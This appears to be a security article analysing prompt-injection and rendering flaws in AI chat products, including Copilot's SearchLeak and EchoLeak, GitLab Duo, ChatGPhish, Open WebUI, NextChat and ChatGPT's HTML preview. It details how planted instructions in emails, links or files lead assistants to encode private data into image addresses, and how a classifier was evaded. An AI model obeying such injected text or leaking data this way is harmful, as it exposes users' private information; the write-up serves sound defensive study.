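| The finished answer | The page turns everything into a code block, and the tag appears as text | Yes |

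By the time the last step removes the image, the browser has already sent the request. A tester who examines the finished page will find no image in the DOM and may conclude that the protection works. The flaw shows up only in the browser's record of network requests.

Varonis calls this a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. The attacker wins easily because the browser requests the image almost as soon as the tag is complete. They can gain more time by asking the model to write a long passage after the tag.

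The page therefore has to clean the answer every time it redraws it:

```js
answer += piece;
box.innerHTML = DOMPurify.sanitize(render(answer), rules);
```

Here `render` converts Markdown to HTML and `rules` is an allowlist that excludes images. The code cleans the whole answer so far, not just the newest piece, because a tag may arrive in two halves and a filter may recognise neither. If a script assigns the HTML to an element before removing the images, the browser may already have requested them, even if the element is not yet on the screen. DOMPurify avoids this by parsing the HTML in a separate document.

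Cleaning at every redraw takes more work. If an answer arrives in 1,000 equal pieces, the page cleans about half of the full text on average each time, so the total is roughly 500 times the work of cleaning it once. This may tempt developers to leave the cleaning to the end. They can instead redraw only a few times a second, or show the arriving answer through `textContent` and add the formatting when it is complete.

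### How Bing carried the data past the policy

Copilot's page also had a Content Security Policy listing the hosts it could load images from. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser would have blocked a direct request to it. But Microsoft had approved every address at Bing, its search engine.

People can search Bing with a picture by supplying its address, and Bing's servers download the picture to analyse it. Varonis pointed the image tag at this function, using a Bing address that contained the attacker's address, which in turn contained the stolen title. Bing was on the list, so the browser sent the request. Bing's server then tried to download the picture from the attacker's server, which recorded the title.

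The policy has no effect on what a server does after receiving a request. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means getting a server to send a request the attacker chooses, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did with their concert-ticket site. In SearchLeak, the attacker only needed Bing to pass on a piece of text, and a company watching its own network would have seen only traffic to Bing.

A developer who approves a host approves every function on it, including those that other teams add later. Link previews, image resizers and translation pages often fetch an address for the user, and any of them can pass data to that address. Varonis recommends checking approved hosts for such functions.

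Redirects are a smaller problem, because the browser checks the destination of each redirect against the policy and blocks hosts that aren't listed. But a redirect can defeat a policy that approves only part of a host. Suppose a developer approves only one folder of pictures on Bing, which excludes the image search. Browsers ignore the folder when they check an address reached through a redirect, so if any approved address redirects to a destination of the attacker's choice, the attacker can use it to reach the image search.

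### Two earlier cases: EchoLeak and GitLab Duo

Microsoft had faced a very similar attack on the same product a year earlier. Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported EchoLeak in January 2025. The attacker sent the victim an email, and Copilot leaked data when it later retrieved that email to answer the victim's question. The victim didn't even have to click a link.

To make this likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on several common topics, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each. The email got past Microsoft's classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection, because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The instructions asked for the most sensitive information available to Copilot and told it not to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons.

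Copilot's page removed links and images that pointed outside the company. But Markdown lets an author put an address on a separate line and refer to it by a label. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the filter did not recognise this notation. An image written this way reached the browser, where the Content Security Policy would have blocked a request to an unknown host.

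The researchers therefore went through the approved hosts. They first found a function in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, that fetched outside addresses, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A function in Microsoft Teams did the same without an invitation. Ravia published Copilot's list of approved picture sources, which had 29 different entries, including Bing. The host that Varonis used in 2026 had thus been on a published list for a year.

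Legit Security, a software security company, found a simpler case in GitLab Duo, the assistant on the code-hosting site GitLab. Its *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how Duo followed instructions in source code, comments and descriptions of proposed changes. The researchers could hide these instructions from readers, for instance as white text in math notation. In the demonstration, a developer asked Duo an ordinary question about a file in a public project. Instructions in the file made Duo fetch code from a private project that the developer could see, encode it in Base64 and add it to an image's address.

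GitLab used DOMPurify, whose default list allows images. Legit Security also blamed streaming, because Duo's page turned each line into HTML before it was clear whether the line belonged to a code block. That may have helped the tag get through the Markdown renderer, but DOMPurify would still have kept the tag if it was outside a code block once the response was complete. Unlike Copilot's page, Duo's let the browser request the image directly from the attacker's server, so no approved host had to pass on the data.

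| | GitLab Duo | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the instructions | Hidden text in a public project | An email | A link to Copilot's search |
| Victim's action | Asks Duo about the project | Asks Copilot about a topic in the email | Clicks the link |
| How the image got through | The sanitiser allowed images | The filter missed one way of writing them in Markdown | The page displayed the answer before cleaning it |
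| Route to the attacker | Direct request | Through Teams | Through Bing |
| Publication | May 2025 | June 2025 | June 2026 |

GitLab's fix is the easiest to assess. Duo no longer displays images, forms and similar elements that point outside `gitlab.com`, which blocks the route no matter how an attacker words the instructions. GitLab also told Legit Security that it had dealt with the prompt injection, but Legit Security doesn't say how.

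Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and reported that no customers had been affected. It seems to have released few details. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and the patches reportedly let companies restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Stripping markup from emails would not have stopped SearchLeak, because its instructions arrived in a link.

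Microsoft also fixed SearchLeak on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. Varonis doesn't report which of the three weaknesses Microsoft repaired. Fixing any one would have broken this chain, but the other two could still have been useful in a different attack. Microsoft had written in July 2025 that it looks beyond each reported flaw and protects against variants. SearchLeak was such a variant, since it again combined an image with an approved Microsoft host that fetches addresses for others.

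The official severity scores are not very useful for comparing the two Copilot attacks. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 but still labelled it critical, and the database again gave 7.5, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. No one reported a real attack in either case.

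### Closing the way out

Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete data leak in a production AI system. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In February 2024, Rehberger had also reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email make Copilot look for sensitive messages and hide their contents in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it that July, according to Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024). The victim had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak worked without a click.

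Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta": a system can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send data out. An assistant that searches company email needs to read private data and can hardly avoid reading text from strangers. Loading images from outside, which gives it a way to send data out, is usually the easiest of the three to give up.

Reddy and Gujral recommend a strict policy that allows only the application's own hosts, with no entries that cover whole domains. They also suggest that the page load all its images through a signed proxy server. Each image address includes a signature and an expiry time, and the proxy rejects any address without a valid signature, which the model can't produce because it doesn't have the key. But this helps only if the application chooses which images to sign. If it signs every image address in an answer, the proxy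 will deliver the stolen data just as Bing did. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so their ratings of these defences are predictions.

Closing the image route doesn't help if the assistant can open web pages itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research function that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to collect data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The research service made the request, so the victim's browser might have no trace of it, and a sanitiser in the chat page could not have blocked it.

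### ChatGPhish: false notices inside an answer

The attacks on Copilot and GitLab Duo stole data, whereas ChatGPhish, in which a web page made ChatGPT show a false security notice with a QR code, was meant mainly to deceive. Permiso's researchers added instructions to a project description on GitHub for ChatGPT to answer in a fixed format, with the real summary first and a message about the user's account second. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise the page, it followed the instructions, and the message contained a working link to the researchers' site. The same text worked on an ordinary web page that the researchers had set up.

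The researchers used Firefox's menu for summarising a page, but Permiso's *ChatGPhish* stresses that the browser was not at fault. Firefox only passed the page's text to ChatGPT, which displayed links and pictures from that page without marking where they came from.

ChatGPT also loaded the images automatically, which gave the attacker's server the user's IP address, the browser type and the time the answer appeared. If the summarised page is on the attacker's own server, the attacker already has most of this from the user's visit. The leak is more useful on GitHub, which loads images in project descriptions through its own servers and so hides readers from the author. Permiso did not show that the instructions could add anything from the user's conversations to an image's URL.

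Permiso reported the problem on April 29, 2026. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce it. After a more detailed report on May 1, OpenAI classified the problem first as not applicable and then as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for clarification on May 7 and published its findings on May 29. Two days later, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* concluded that OpenAI apparently had not fixed it. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a fix since. The "duplicate" label suggests that OpenAI already knew of the problem, but it does not show whether OpenAI planned to change anything.

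### Is it a vulnerability if no script runs?

Companies often decline to treat such reports as vulnerabilities, for understandable reasons. A summary has to repeat some of what a page contains, and a page can contain lies. Microsoft says it counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for example by leaking data or taking an action the user did not intend. Without such a rule, any change a web page caused in the tone of a summary would count as a vulnerability.

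But companies apply this rule differently. In October 2025 the security company Checkmarx reported to Microsoft that an image in Copilot Chat could send a secret key from a programmer's working environment to an attacker. According to Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, Microsoft said this was not a vulnerability because it needed several unusual actions by the user, did not work reliably and came with warnings. These are reasonable grounds for a lower rating, but the data still left in much the same way as in EchoLeak, which Microsoft had rated 9.3.

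Google's assistant, Gemini, doesn't display external images, which blocks leaks that need no click. It still displays links, and when Checkmarx reported that these could carry private data, Google closed the report as infeasible to fix and not severe enough to track as a security bug. Google removes links to sites it knows are malicious, but an attacker can register a new domain. Microsoft had fixed this kind of leak in Copilot in 2024, so the two companies evidently disagree about whether a leak is acceptable if it requires the user to click.

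In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti described ChatGPhish as "a trust boundary problem" rather than fundamentally a model problem. Someone who reads a false notice on an unknown website can see that site's address, but in ChatGPT the same notice appears under OpenAI's address and in the same style as the rest of the answer.

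An image that sends private data out should count as a vulnerability even if no script runs, because the data leaks either way. A false sentence is different, because it would remain even if the page used `textContent` to display the answer as plain text. The working link and the automatic picture in ChatGPhish are somewhere in between, but the application's developers decide whether to display them. They could show each link's full address and the page it came from, and load pictures only when the user asks. Amazon went further and stopped displaying links in Amazon Q for Business answers after a report that they could leak data.

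## Open WebUI: an isolated preview with the wrong permissions

A sanitiser suits answers that people only read. But users also ask models for small programs, such as a mortgage calculator or a quiz, which need JavaScript. If a sanitiser removed the script, the calculator's buttons would do nothing. Many chat applications therefore have a preview that runs the model's page in an iframe beside the conversation.

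The application can't tell in advance which scripts are harmless, so it has to run them all and limit what they can reach. The iframe's `sandbox` attribute sets those limits. Open WebUI, an open-source chat application that organisations run on their own servers, used the attribute, but with a combination of permissions that removed most of the protection.

### What each permission does

A preview usually puts the model's page in the iframe's `srcdoc` attribute. By default the sandbox blocks scripts, forms and pop-up windows there and gives the page an origin that matches no other, which WHATWG's *The iframe element* calls an opaque origin. The developer restores abilities with keywords:

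- `allow-scripts` lets the page run JavaScript, which almost every preview needs.
- `allow-forms` lets it submit forms. A false sign-in form could use this to send off a password, although a script could send the password without it.
- `allow-popups` lets it open new windows. They stay sandboxed unless the developer also adds `allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox`.
- `allow-modals` lets it open dialogs such as the alert box. The developers of Hugging Face's chat application removed this permission because previews can open without a click and a dialog can block the surrounding page, according to a change description on SemanticDiff.
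- `allow-same-origin` gives the page its real origin back. The name is easy to misread as a restriction to the same origin, but the keyword removes a restriction.

For a page that the application itself supplies through `srcdoc`, the important combinations are these:

| Permissions | Frame's origin | What a script in the frame can read |
|---|---|---|
| No `sandbox` attribute | The application's | The application's page and storage, including any token there |
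| `sandbox` without keywords | Opaque | Nothing, because no script runs |
| `allow-scripts` | Opaque | The frame's own contents and messages sent to it |
| `allow-same-origin` | The application's | Nothing, because no script runs |
| `allow-scripts allow-same-origin` | The application's | The application's page and storage, including any token there |

### How the pair cancels the isolation

Open WebUI's preview had `allow-scripts`, `allow-forms` and `allow-same-origin`. Testers working for a customer found the problem in version 0.5.4, and it later received the number CVE-2026-45303. The advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Open WebUI has stored XSS via the HTML renedering view*, describes a prompt that asks for an HTML form with a particular script in it. The attack then runs as follows:

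1. The model writes the page, and Open WebUI copies it into the preview frame.
2. Open WebUI supplied the content, so the content's real origin is Open WebUI's. `allow-same-origin` lets the frame keep that origin.
3. `allow-scripts` lets the script run.
4. The script asks for the session token in Open WebUI's local storage. Its origin matches, so the browser hands the token over.
5. The script sends the token to another server, which the sandbox doesn't prevent.

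A script in this position can also escape the sandbox entirely. WHATWG warns that the script can access the surrounding page, delete the `sandbox` attribute from its own frame and reload the frame. The reload is necessary because the browser applies the change only to the next page the frame loads. An attacker does not need to escape the sandbox to steal the token.

The same pair is reasonable for content from another site. One WHATWG example allows scripts, forms and same origin for an embedded map. The map's origin is `https://maps.example.com`, so its scripts can use the map company's data but not the surrounding page's. If a developer copies that line into a preview that shares the page's origin, the preview's scripts can use the page's data. Some code checkers catch this mistake, including Biome, whose *noUnsafeIframeSandbox (HTML)* rule reports the pair as an error. The rule checks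 the attribute, so it would presumably flag the harmless map as well.

The testers noted that the preview blocked alert boxes because it lacked `allow-modals`. Anyone who tried the usual `alert(1)` would have seen nothing and might have concluded that the preview was safe.

They described the flaw as basically self-XSS, but gave four ways to use it against someone else. An attacker could persuade the victim to enter the prompt, share a chat that the victim then clones, hide the instruction in a file that the victim uploads and asks to see, or get the victim to import a saved chat. They considered exploitation very unlikely, but OSV's *CVE-2026-45303* (2026) rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. Version 0.6.5 fixed the flaw, but the entry didn't appear until May 15, 2026, when that version was long out of date.

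### The same mistake in two more frames

According to CraftedSignal (2026), versions up to 0.6.43 had another frame, for content embedded in a reply, with both permissions hardcoded. An attacker could put a malicious page in that frame by editing a chat's history by hand.

The same pair of permissions returned in version 0.9.0. By then Open WebUI had repaired the original preview, made same origin an optional setting, off by default, and added a Content Security Policy to the previewed page. But the developers added a second preview for HTML files on a terminal server, a machine on which the model can run commands and store files. This preview ignored the setting and always allowed both permissions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70486* (2026) dates the advisory to August 4, 2026.

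The attack worked only if an administrator had connected a terminal server that both the attacker and the victim could use. The attacker also had to get a malicious file written and displayed, either through prompt injection or by persuading someone to do it. The victim only needed to have the chat open, because the model's `display_file` tool opened the preview without a click. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3641* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 8.2, which differs from the first preview flaw's score only because the victim doesn't have to do anything.

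Version 0.11.0 made the second preview obey the setting. However, the file still has an address on the application's own origin, and by default the server adds no policy to it. WHATWG warns that a sandbox helps little if an attacker can persuade someone to open such a file outside the frame, so this risk may remain. Serving the files from a separate domain would remove it.

Hugging Face's developers have automated tests that load a preview in a real browser and check what it can and can't do. If Open WebUI had run such a test on every preview, it would probably have found the second flaw before release.

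### NextChat: scripts without the application's origin

NextChat, another open-source chat application, has an advisory similar to Open WebUI's. MITRE's *CVE-2025-50733* (2025) describes a prompt that makes the model write a malicious script, which runs in the HTML preview because the frame has `allow-scripts`. According to the record, the script could steal API keys (passwords that programs use to access paid services) from local storage and act on the user's behalf.

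NextChat's code casts doubt on this. A copy stored on Hugging Face in May 2025, three months before the record appeared, allows forms, dialogs and scripts in the frame but omits `allow-same-origin`. The frame therefore has an opaque origin, and the browser blocks its scripts from reading NextChat's storage. The record doesn't name an affected version, so another version may have allowed more. But the only cause it gives is `allow-scripts`, which would not expose the keys on its own.

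A malicious preview could still show a false sign-in form under NextChat's address and send out whatever the user typed. NextChat can also create links to saved previews, so the person who sees the form need not be the one who wrote the prompt.

The script can also send messages to the surrounding page, which doesn't check who sent them. The page uses them only to set the frame's height, up to a limit, and to name a downloaded file, so a false message can do very little. CISA scored the flaw 6.1 and rated its technical impact as partial. Both fit the code better than the record's description does.

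The usual test, `alert(1)`, was misleading in both applications. NextChat allows dialogs, so a box opens even though the script can't read the keys. In Open WebUI no box appeared, although the script could read the token. A better test is to have the script write the value of `self.origin` into the preview. An isolated frame shows `null`, while Open WebUI's would have shown the application's own address.

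### A model server that could send code

Open WebUI also has a Direct Connections feature, which links the chat page to any model server that works like OpenAI's. In October 2025, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks found a flaw in it, CVE-2025-64496, that let a malicious server run JavaScript in the user's page without sending any HTML.

Simonovich (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Discovered in Open WebUI Enables Account Takeover and Remote Code Execution* that the server sends its answer as a stream of events, most of which contain pieces of text. But Open WebUI also recognised an `execute` event, and when one arrived, the page ran the code it contained under the page's own origin. The code never passed through a preview frame or an HTML parser, so neither a sandbox nor a sanitiser would have stopped it.

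The attacker's server can be a short program that answers every message with the same event, with no model behind it. This makes the attack more dependable than getting a model to write markup, but the attacker still needs someone to connect to the server. Simonovich imagined a colleague sharing the address of what seems to be a local Llama model, or a stranger in an online community offering a free alternative to GPT-4.

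| Step | Condition | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting | An administrator has turned on Direct Connections, and a user adds the attacker's server | A server that can send events to the page |
| Running the script | The user sends the false model any message | Code in Open WebUI's origin |
| Stealing the token | The token is in local storage | The user's session |
| Taking over the account | The token is still valid | Chats, documents and any keys they contain |
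| Running code on the server | The user has permission to create tools | Control of the server |

Direct Connections are off by default, so the attacker may have to persuade an administrator as well as a user, as NVD's *CVE-2025-64496 Detail* points out. The later steps are easier because tokens last a long time by default and a single message is enough to steal one.

In Lenovo's case, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get from the browser to the server. In Open WebUI, an attacker doesn't need one, because users with a permission called `workspace.tools` can create tools, which are Python programs that the server runs for the model. With such a user's token, an attacker can create a tool that reads the whole chat database or attacks other computers on the network. If the user lacks this permission, the damage is limited to that user's account.

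Tools exist to run Python, so an administrator who lets someone create them has in effect given that person control of the server. Simonovich nonetheless counts the lack of a sandbox around tools as a second vulnerability. The two later preview flaws could also let an attacker run code on the server if the victim was an administrator. The August advisory also lists victims who can create functions, another kind of server-side program.

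Simonovich recommends moving the token to a short-lived cookie that scripts can't read. That would prevent a malicious script from stealing the token, but the script could still send requests from the open page, and one request is enough to create a tool. Limiting who can create tools protects the server in either case.

Open WebUI's first patch, on October 19, was incomplete. Version 0.6.35 blocks `execute` events from Direct Connections, and the project disclosed the flaw on November 7. NVD lists "0.6.224 and prior" as vulnerable, which, taken literally, includes the fixed version, 0.6.35. Simonovich gives 0.6.34 as the last affected version.

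### Why the severity scores differ

Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Severity Flaw in Open WebUI Affects AI Connections* gave the flaw 7.3 out of 10, and TechRadar's *This WebUI vulnerability allows remote code execution* gave it 8.0. Both scores come from the same system, which combines ratings for how hard an attack is and what it damages. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-64496* lists ratings that produce 7.3, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-45528* (2025) lists ratings that produce 8.0. They differ only in that the higher score assumes the attack can also make the system unavailable. An attacker could hardly do that with a stolen ordinary account but could with control of the server, so the disagreement is probably about whether to count the last step, taking over the server.

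Scores for different flaws are even harder to compare. The first preview flaw scores 7.7, more than the lower score for Direct Connections, although its finders thought exploitation very unlikely and the attacker steals the same token. It scores higher because its score is based on the assumption that the damage spreads beyond the faulty component, and neither Direct Connections score is. Without that assumption, the preview flaw would score 6.4. An administrator learns more from checking whether Direct Connections are on and who can create tools than from comparing scores.

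### Datasette Apps: a sandbox with a network policy

Even a correctly sandboxed script can send data out. This matters little if the frame contains only a calculator, but some previews need private data to be useful. In June 2026 Simon Willison released Datasette Apps, an extension to the open-source database exploration tool Datasette. It lets people build small pages, often with a model's help, that query the data. *Datasette Apps* (Willison, 2026) describes two browser features that together make this possible.

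The first is a frame with `allow-scripts` and `allow-forms` but without `allow-same-origin`, so an app can't read Datasette's cookies, storage or page. The second is a Content Security Policy at the top of the app's HTML:

```text
default-src 'none'; script-src 'unsafe-inline';
style-src 'unsafe-inline'; img-src data: blob:;
```

The first rule blocks everything the others don't allow. The others permit scripts and styles written in the page itself, and images already in the browser. On an ordinary page, `'unsafe-inline'` is a bad sign because it lets injected scripts run. Here the whole page is untrusted but is supposed to run, and the policy is meant to stop it from contacting other servers.

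A malicious script might try to delete the policy, since it is part of the page. *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?* (Willison, 2026) reports tests in Chromium and Firefox in which removing or changing the meta tag had no effect, because the browser had already applied the policy.

A policy sent by the server is more common, and many services put their frames on a separate domain. Willison explained in a discussion reproduced in Hacker News' *Datasette Apps* that people run Datasette on their own laptops, and he didn't want to make them register a domain first. One commenter objected that a Content Security Policy is no substitute for a sandbox. Willison agreed and said this was why he used both.

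An app has no access to data until its creator selects databases for it. The app then sends query requests to the surrounding page, which checks each one before running it. The two communicate through `MessageChannel`, a private connection that closes if the frame moves to another page. Apps can change data only through queries that someone has saved and approved for them.

The first design still had a serious flaw, which Claude Fable 5 found when Willison asked it for a security review. Users could add hosts to their own app's policy. A user with few rights could therefore add their own server, write an app that collects everything it can read, and persuade an administrator to open it. The app's queries would run with the administrator's rights, and the policy would allow the app to send the results to the user's server. Willison restricted the choice of hosts to trusted staff, who can also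 approve a list for everyone else.

Anyone copying the combination should add a rule for forms. `default-src` doesn't cover them, so if the sandbox allows forms and the policy has no `form-action` rule, a form can send data to any server. A script may also be able to leak data by navigating its own frame to an outside address that contains it, because the rules above control what a page loads but not where it navigates. smallstack's *Web Component Security Model* acknowledges a limitation involving navigation in its own similar design. The surrounding page can restrict the frame's destinations with a `frame-src` rule in its own policy.

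## ChatGPT's HTML preview: how isolated code reached the main page

An isolated frame can't read the page around it, but it can send that page messages. In October 2026 the security company Parameter used two such messages from ChatGPT's HTML preview to run a script in ChatGPT's own origin, even though the preview's isolation worked as designed. According to *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026), a victim only had to open a link to a shared conversation while signed in to ChatGPT.

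ChatGPT can turn an HTML code block into a small working page. It runs that page in a restricted frame at a separate web address, so the browser treats it as a different website. When Parameter's code in the preview tried to read the main page's DOM, the browser blocked it. The researchers then looked for something in the main page that the preview could still communicate with.

### From a graph to the signed-in page

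They found it in a conversation with an interactive graph. To draw the graph, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, an open-source library for entering and displaying formulas, into the main page. MathLive includes an on-screen keyboard, and loading the library also installed a listener for messages about that keyboard. Whoever added the graph probably assumed it would only draw. A review of the listeners MathLive installs would have revealed this one, and running the graph in its own frame would have kept them out of the main page.

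The listener accepted messages from any sender. MathLive can compare the sender's origin with the page's own, but here its origin policy was `none`. It also didn't require the sender to be a window it had already approved. In effect, any sender that used the right message format was treated as part of the site, although anyone can read that format in the library's public code. Comparing the two origins would have been enough to reject the preview's messages.

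The preview sent one message that replaced the keyboard's layout with the researchers' HTML and another that opened the keyboard. MathLive joined the new layout into a string and assigned it to `innerHTML` in the main page, which is reasonable only if every layout comes from the site's own developers. Before the assignment, a function called `createHTML` marked the string as trusted and returned it unchanged. A sanitiser at that point would have stopped the attack, because the researchers' next step needed a frame, and DOMPurify and `setHTML` remove frames by default.

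No JavaScript had yet run in the main page, because `innerHTML` doesn't run script elements and ChatGPT's Content Security Policy blocked code written directly into the HTML. The researchers therefore made MathLive insert an iframe with its contents in the `srcdoc` attribute. The browser parses those contents as a new document, where script elements can run. The preview's restrictions didn't apply to this frame, because the main page had created it. The frame had no `sandbox` attribute, so the browser gave it the origin `https://chatgpt.com`. ChatGPT's developers had sandboxed the frames they knew about, but MathLive could create others. A rule allowing only keys and labels in a keyboard layout would have prevented this frame.

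The policy was the only remaining barrier, since a `srcdoc` frame inherits it from the surrounding page. The policy allowed scripts from a few hosts, including YouTube. A YouTube address that returns information about videos supported JSONP, an old method of sharing data between sites. The requesting page puts the name of one of its functions into the address, and the server returns a line of JavaScript that calls the function with the data.

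YouTube checked the name and returned an error if it was invalid. But the error was also JavaScript and began with the rejected name. The researchers sent code in place of the name, YouTube returned it, and the browser ran it as an approved script. OpenAI had assumed that YouTube would return only scripts written by YouTube. Either company could have stopped the attack, YouTube by checking the name before copying it into the response and OpenAI by using a narrower policy.

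The script could now call ChatGPT's interfaces as the victim. The researchers confirmed that it could list the victim's conversations, fetch text from one that had never been shared, and send that text to an outside server. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) describes the data leaving through an image address, as in SearchLeak. Parameter calls the result an account takeover because the same access would let a script change the account as well as read it.

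### Fitting the attack into one link

The first working version was not very threatening because it sent the messages from a ChatGPT App, an add-on that the researchers controlled, and a victim would have had to connect or use the app first. The researchers then tried attaching an HTML file to a conversation. ChatGPT opened the file in the same kind of preview, and it could send the messages. But when they shared the conversation publicly, the shared copy included the attachment but not the graph. Without the graph, ChatGPT didn't load MathLive, so nothing in the main page was listening for the messages.

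The solution was an ordinary conversation with a real graph, followed by a reply in which the assistant wrote the HTML page, both of which were kept in the shared copy. In the most stable version, the victim still had to click "Preview" once. The researchers later marked the HTML so that ChatGPT opened the preview automatically, and the victim only had to click the link. This version worked three times in a separate account, including after a forced reload, and the test's alert box appeared after about four and a half seconds.

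The model's variability gives little protection here, because the attacker can retry in private and then share only the successful reply.

An older attack on ChatGPT had also used shared conversations. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes two 2024 XSS flaws in how ChatGPT handled citations. One let a script in an uploaded HTML file run when the user clicked a citation of that file. At first the attack failed in a shared conversation, because only the account that had uploaded a file could download it. The researcher got around this by storing the file in a public custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured for others), because any account could download files stored there. OpenAI fixed both flaws.

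### Report and reward

Parameter reported the problem through OpenAI's reward programme on October 18, 2026, according to the news site Infobae. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its priority from P2 to P1 on October 21, and fixed it on October 26. Parameter published its report two days later. Its researchers tested the attack only on accounts they controlled. They found no evidence that anyone had used it against real users, but as outsiders they couldn't search OpenAI's logs, so they could have missed such attacks.

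OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison thought "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. His judgement seems fair, because the target only had to open a link to ChatGPT's genuine address. The attack needed five weaknesses to line up, and complicated attacks usually get lower severity scores, which could justify a smaller reward, but all the complexity was in the preparation.

Infobae advises people to open unfamiliar links in a private window without signing in. That would have given the script no session to use, but few people would do this for a link to a site they use every day.

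### What a separate origin guarantees

The preview's separate origin protected the main page against some actions and had no bearing on others:

| Action by code in the preview | Does the separate origin prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Reading the main page's DOM, cookies or storage | Yes |
| Reading answers from ChatGPT's interfaces | Yes, unless the server grants that origin access |
| Sending the main page a message | No |
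| Showing a false sign-in form inside the frame | No |
| Sending data to another server | No, this takes a Content Security Policy |
| Opening windows or moving the whole tab to another address | No, this depends on the sandbox permissions |

The browser enforces the first two rows without any help from the main page, but checking messages is up to the receiving page.

A message sent to a window reaches every listener in that window. OpenAI's own code may have checked the preview's messages correctly, but MathLive's listener also received them and applied its own rules. A private `MessageChannel`, which Datasette Apps uses, protects the messages that the app and the page exchange through it, but doesn't stop the frame from sending ordinary messages to the page's other listeners.

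Suppose a page needs only one thing from its preview, the height of the contents. A careful listener looks like this:

```js
addEventListener("message", (event) => {
  if (event.source !== preview.contentWindow) return;
  if (event.data?.type !== "height") return;
  const height = Number(event.data.value);
  if (height > 0 && height < 2000) {
    preview.style.height = height + "px";
  }
});
```

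The code accepts only one type of message, only from the preview's window, and uses the value only as a number within limits. If an attacker got past the sender check, they could make the preview too tall. In MathLive, the sender check was the main protection because a layout could contain any HTML.

The example compares windows because an origin check can't distinguish between frames with opaque origins. The browser reports the origin of every such frame as `null`, so a page that accepts `null` accepts all of them. If the sender has an ordinary web address, the page should also check the origin, since a frame can move to another site while remaining the same window. The origin must match exactly, because a check that it begins with `https://chatgpt.com` would also accept `https://chatgpt.com.attacker.example`.

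A team can also protect listeners that it didn't write. If the page registers its own listener before it loads any library, that listener can examine messages from the preview and call `stopImmediatePropagation()`, which keeps an event from reaching listeners registered later. This would have protected MathLive without changing the library. But it works only if the page's listener is registered first, and the team has to remember that listener when a new kind of frame needs to send messages.

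### A default that MathLive had weakened

Until spring 2023, MathLive checked senders by default. *Comparing version 0.90.7 to 0.90.8*, a page by Socket, which analyses open-source packages, shows the setting changing from `same-origin` to `none`. The changelog reproduced there lists the change as an improvement and, in the same entry, describes the old policy as "more secure".

The setting controls messages between a formula field and the keyboard, which may be in different frames. The looser default presumably saved work for developers who put fields into embedded frames from other origins. A site with everything in one page didn't benefit from the change, but its listener now accepted messages from other origins. Many developers would not have noticed, because projects often install small updates automatically and this one caused no error.

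After Parameter's report, MathLive restored the check. Infobae reports that since version 0.111.2, published on October 31, the keyboard accepts messages only from its own origin unless a developer approves others. OpenAI had fixed ChatGPT five days earlier, so it must have blocked the attack another way.

Other sites that use MathLive had to install the update themselves, and by October 31 the details of the attack had been public for three days. Such a site can be at risk even without a preview, because an attacker's page could open it in a pop-up window and send it the messages, as in the EqualWeb case. If the site had no Content Security Policy, the attacker wouldn't need YouTube either, because an event handler on an image would run.

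MathLive had mishandled HTML before. Until June 2026, it copied ordinary text inside a formula into the page without escaping it, so a formula could contain a working image tag. MathLive's *Mathfield Changelog* dates the fix, version 0.110.0, to June 8. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54705* (2026) reports that an earlier patch had escaped other parts of a formula but not the text.

OSV's *CVE-2026-54705* (2026), published on July 29, also names the default `createHTML`, which returns its input unchanged. The helper that Parameter encountered in October had been publicly documented for more than two months. Each patch had closed one route to `innerHTML`, and the keyboard attack used another. A site can replace the default helper with its own function, so a team that had added a sanitiser there after reading the advisory could have blocked the keyboard attack as well.

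Any library in the trusted page has the page's full rights, whether OpenAI's engineers or volunteers wrote it. A library that only draws or calculates can often run in a separate frame instead. If MathLive had run in a frame with its own origin, the researchers' HTML would have had that origin too, and their script could not have called ChatGPT's interfaces as the user.

If a library must stay in the main page, developers should check which messages it accepts and where it writes HTML. Chrome's developer tools can list a page's listeners, but only those registered at the time. ChatGPT loaded MathLive for the graph, so a tester who opened a conversation containing only a preview would have found nothing wrong. Tests of a preview should include conversations that use the application's other features, such as graphs, diagrams and videos.

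### When an approved host returns the attacker's script

Like SearchLeak, the attack went through a host that the page's Content Security Policy allowed. Copilot's policy allowed Bing only for images, but ChatGPT's allowed YouTube for scripts, which is more dangerous because whatever an allowed script source returns runs with the page's rights.

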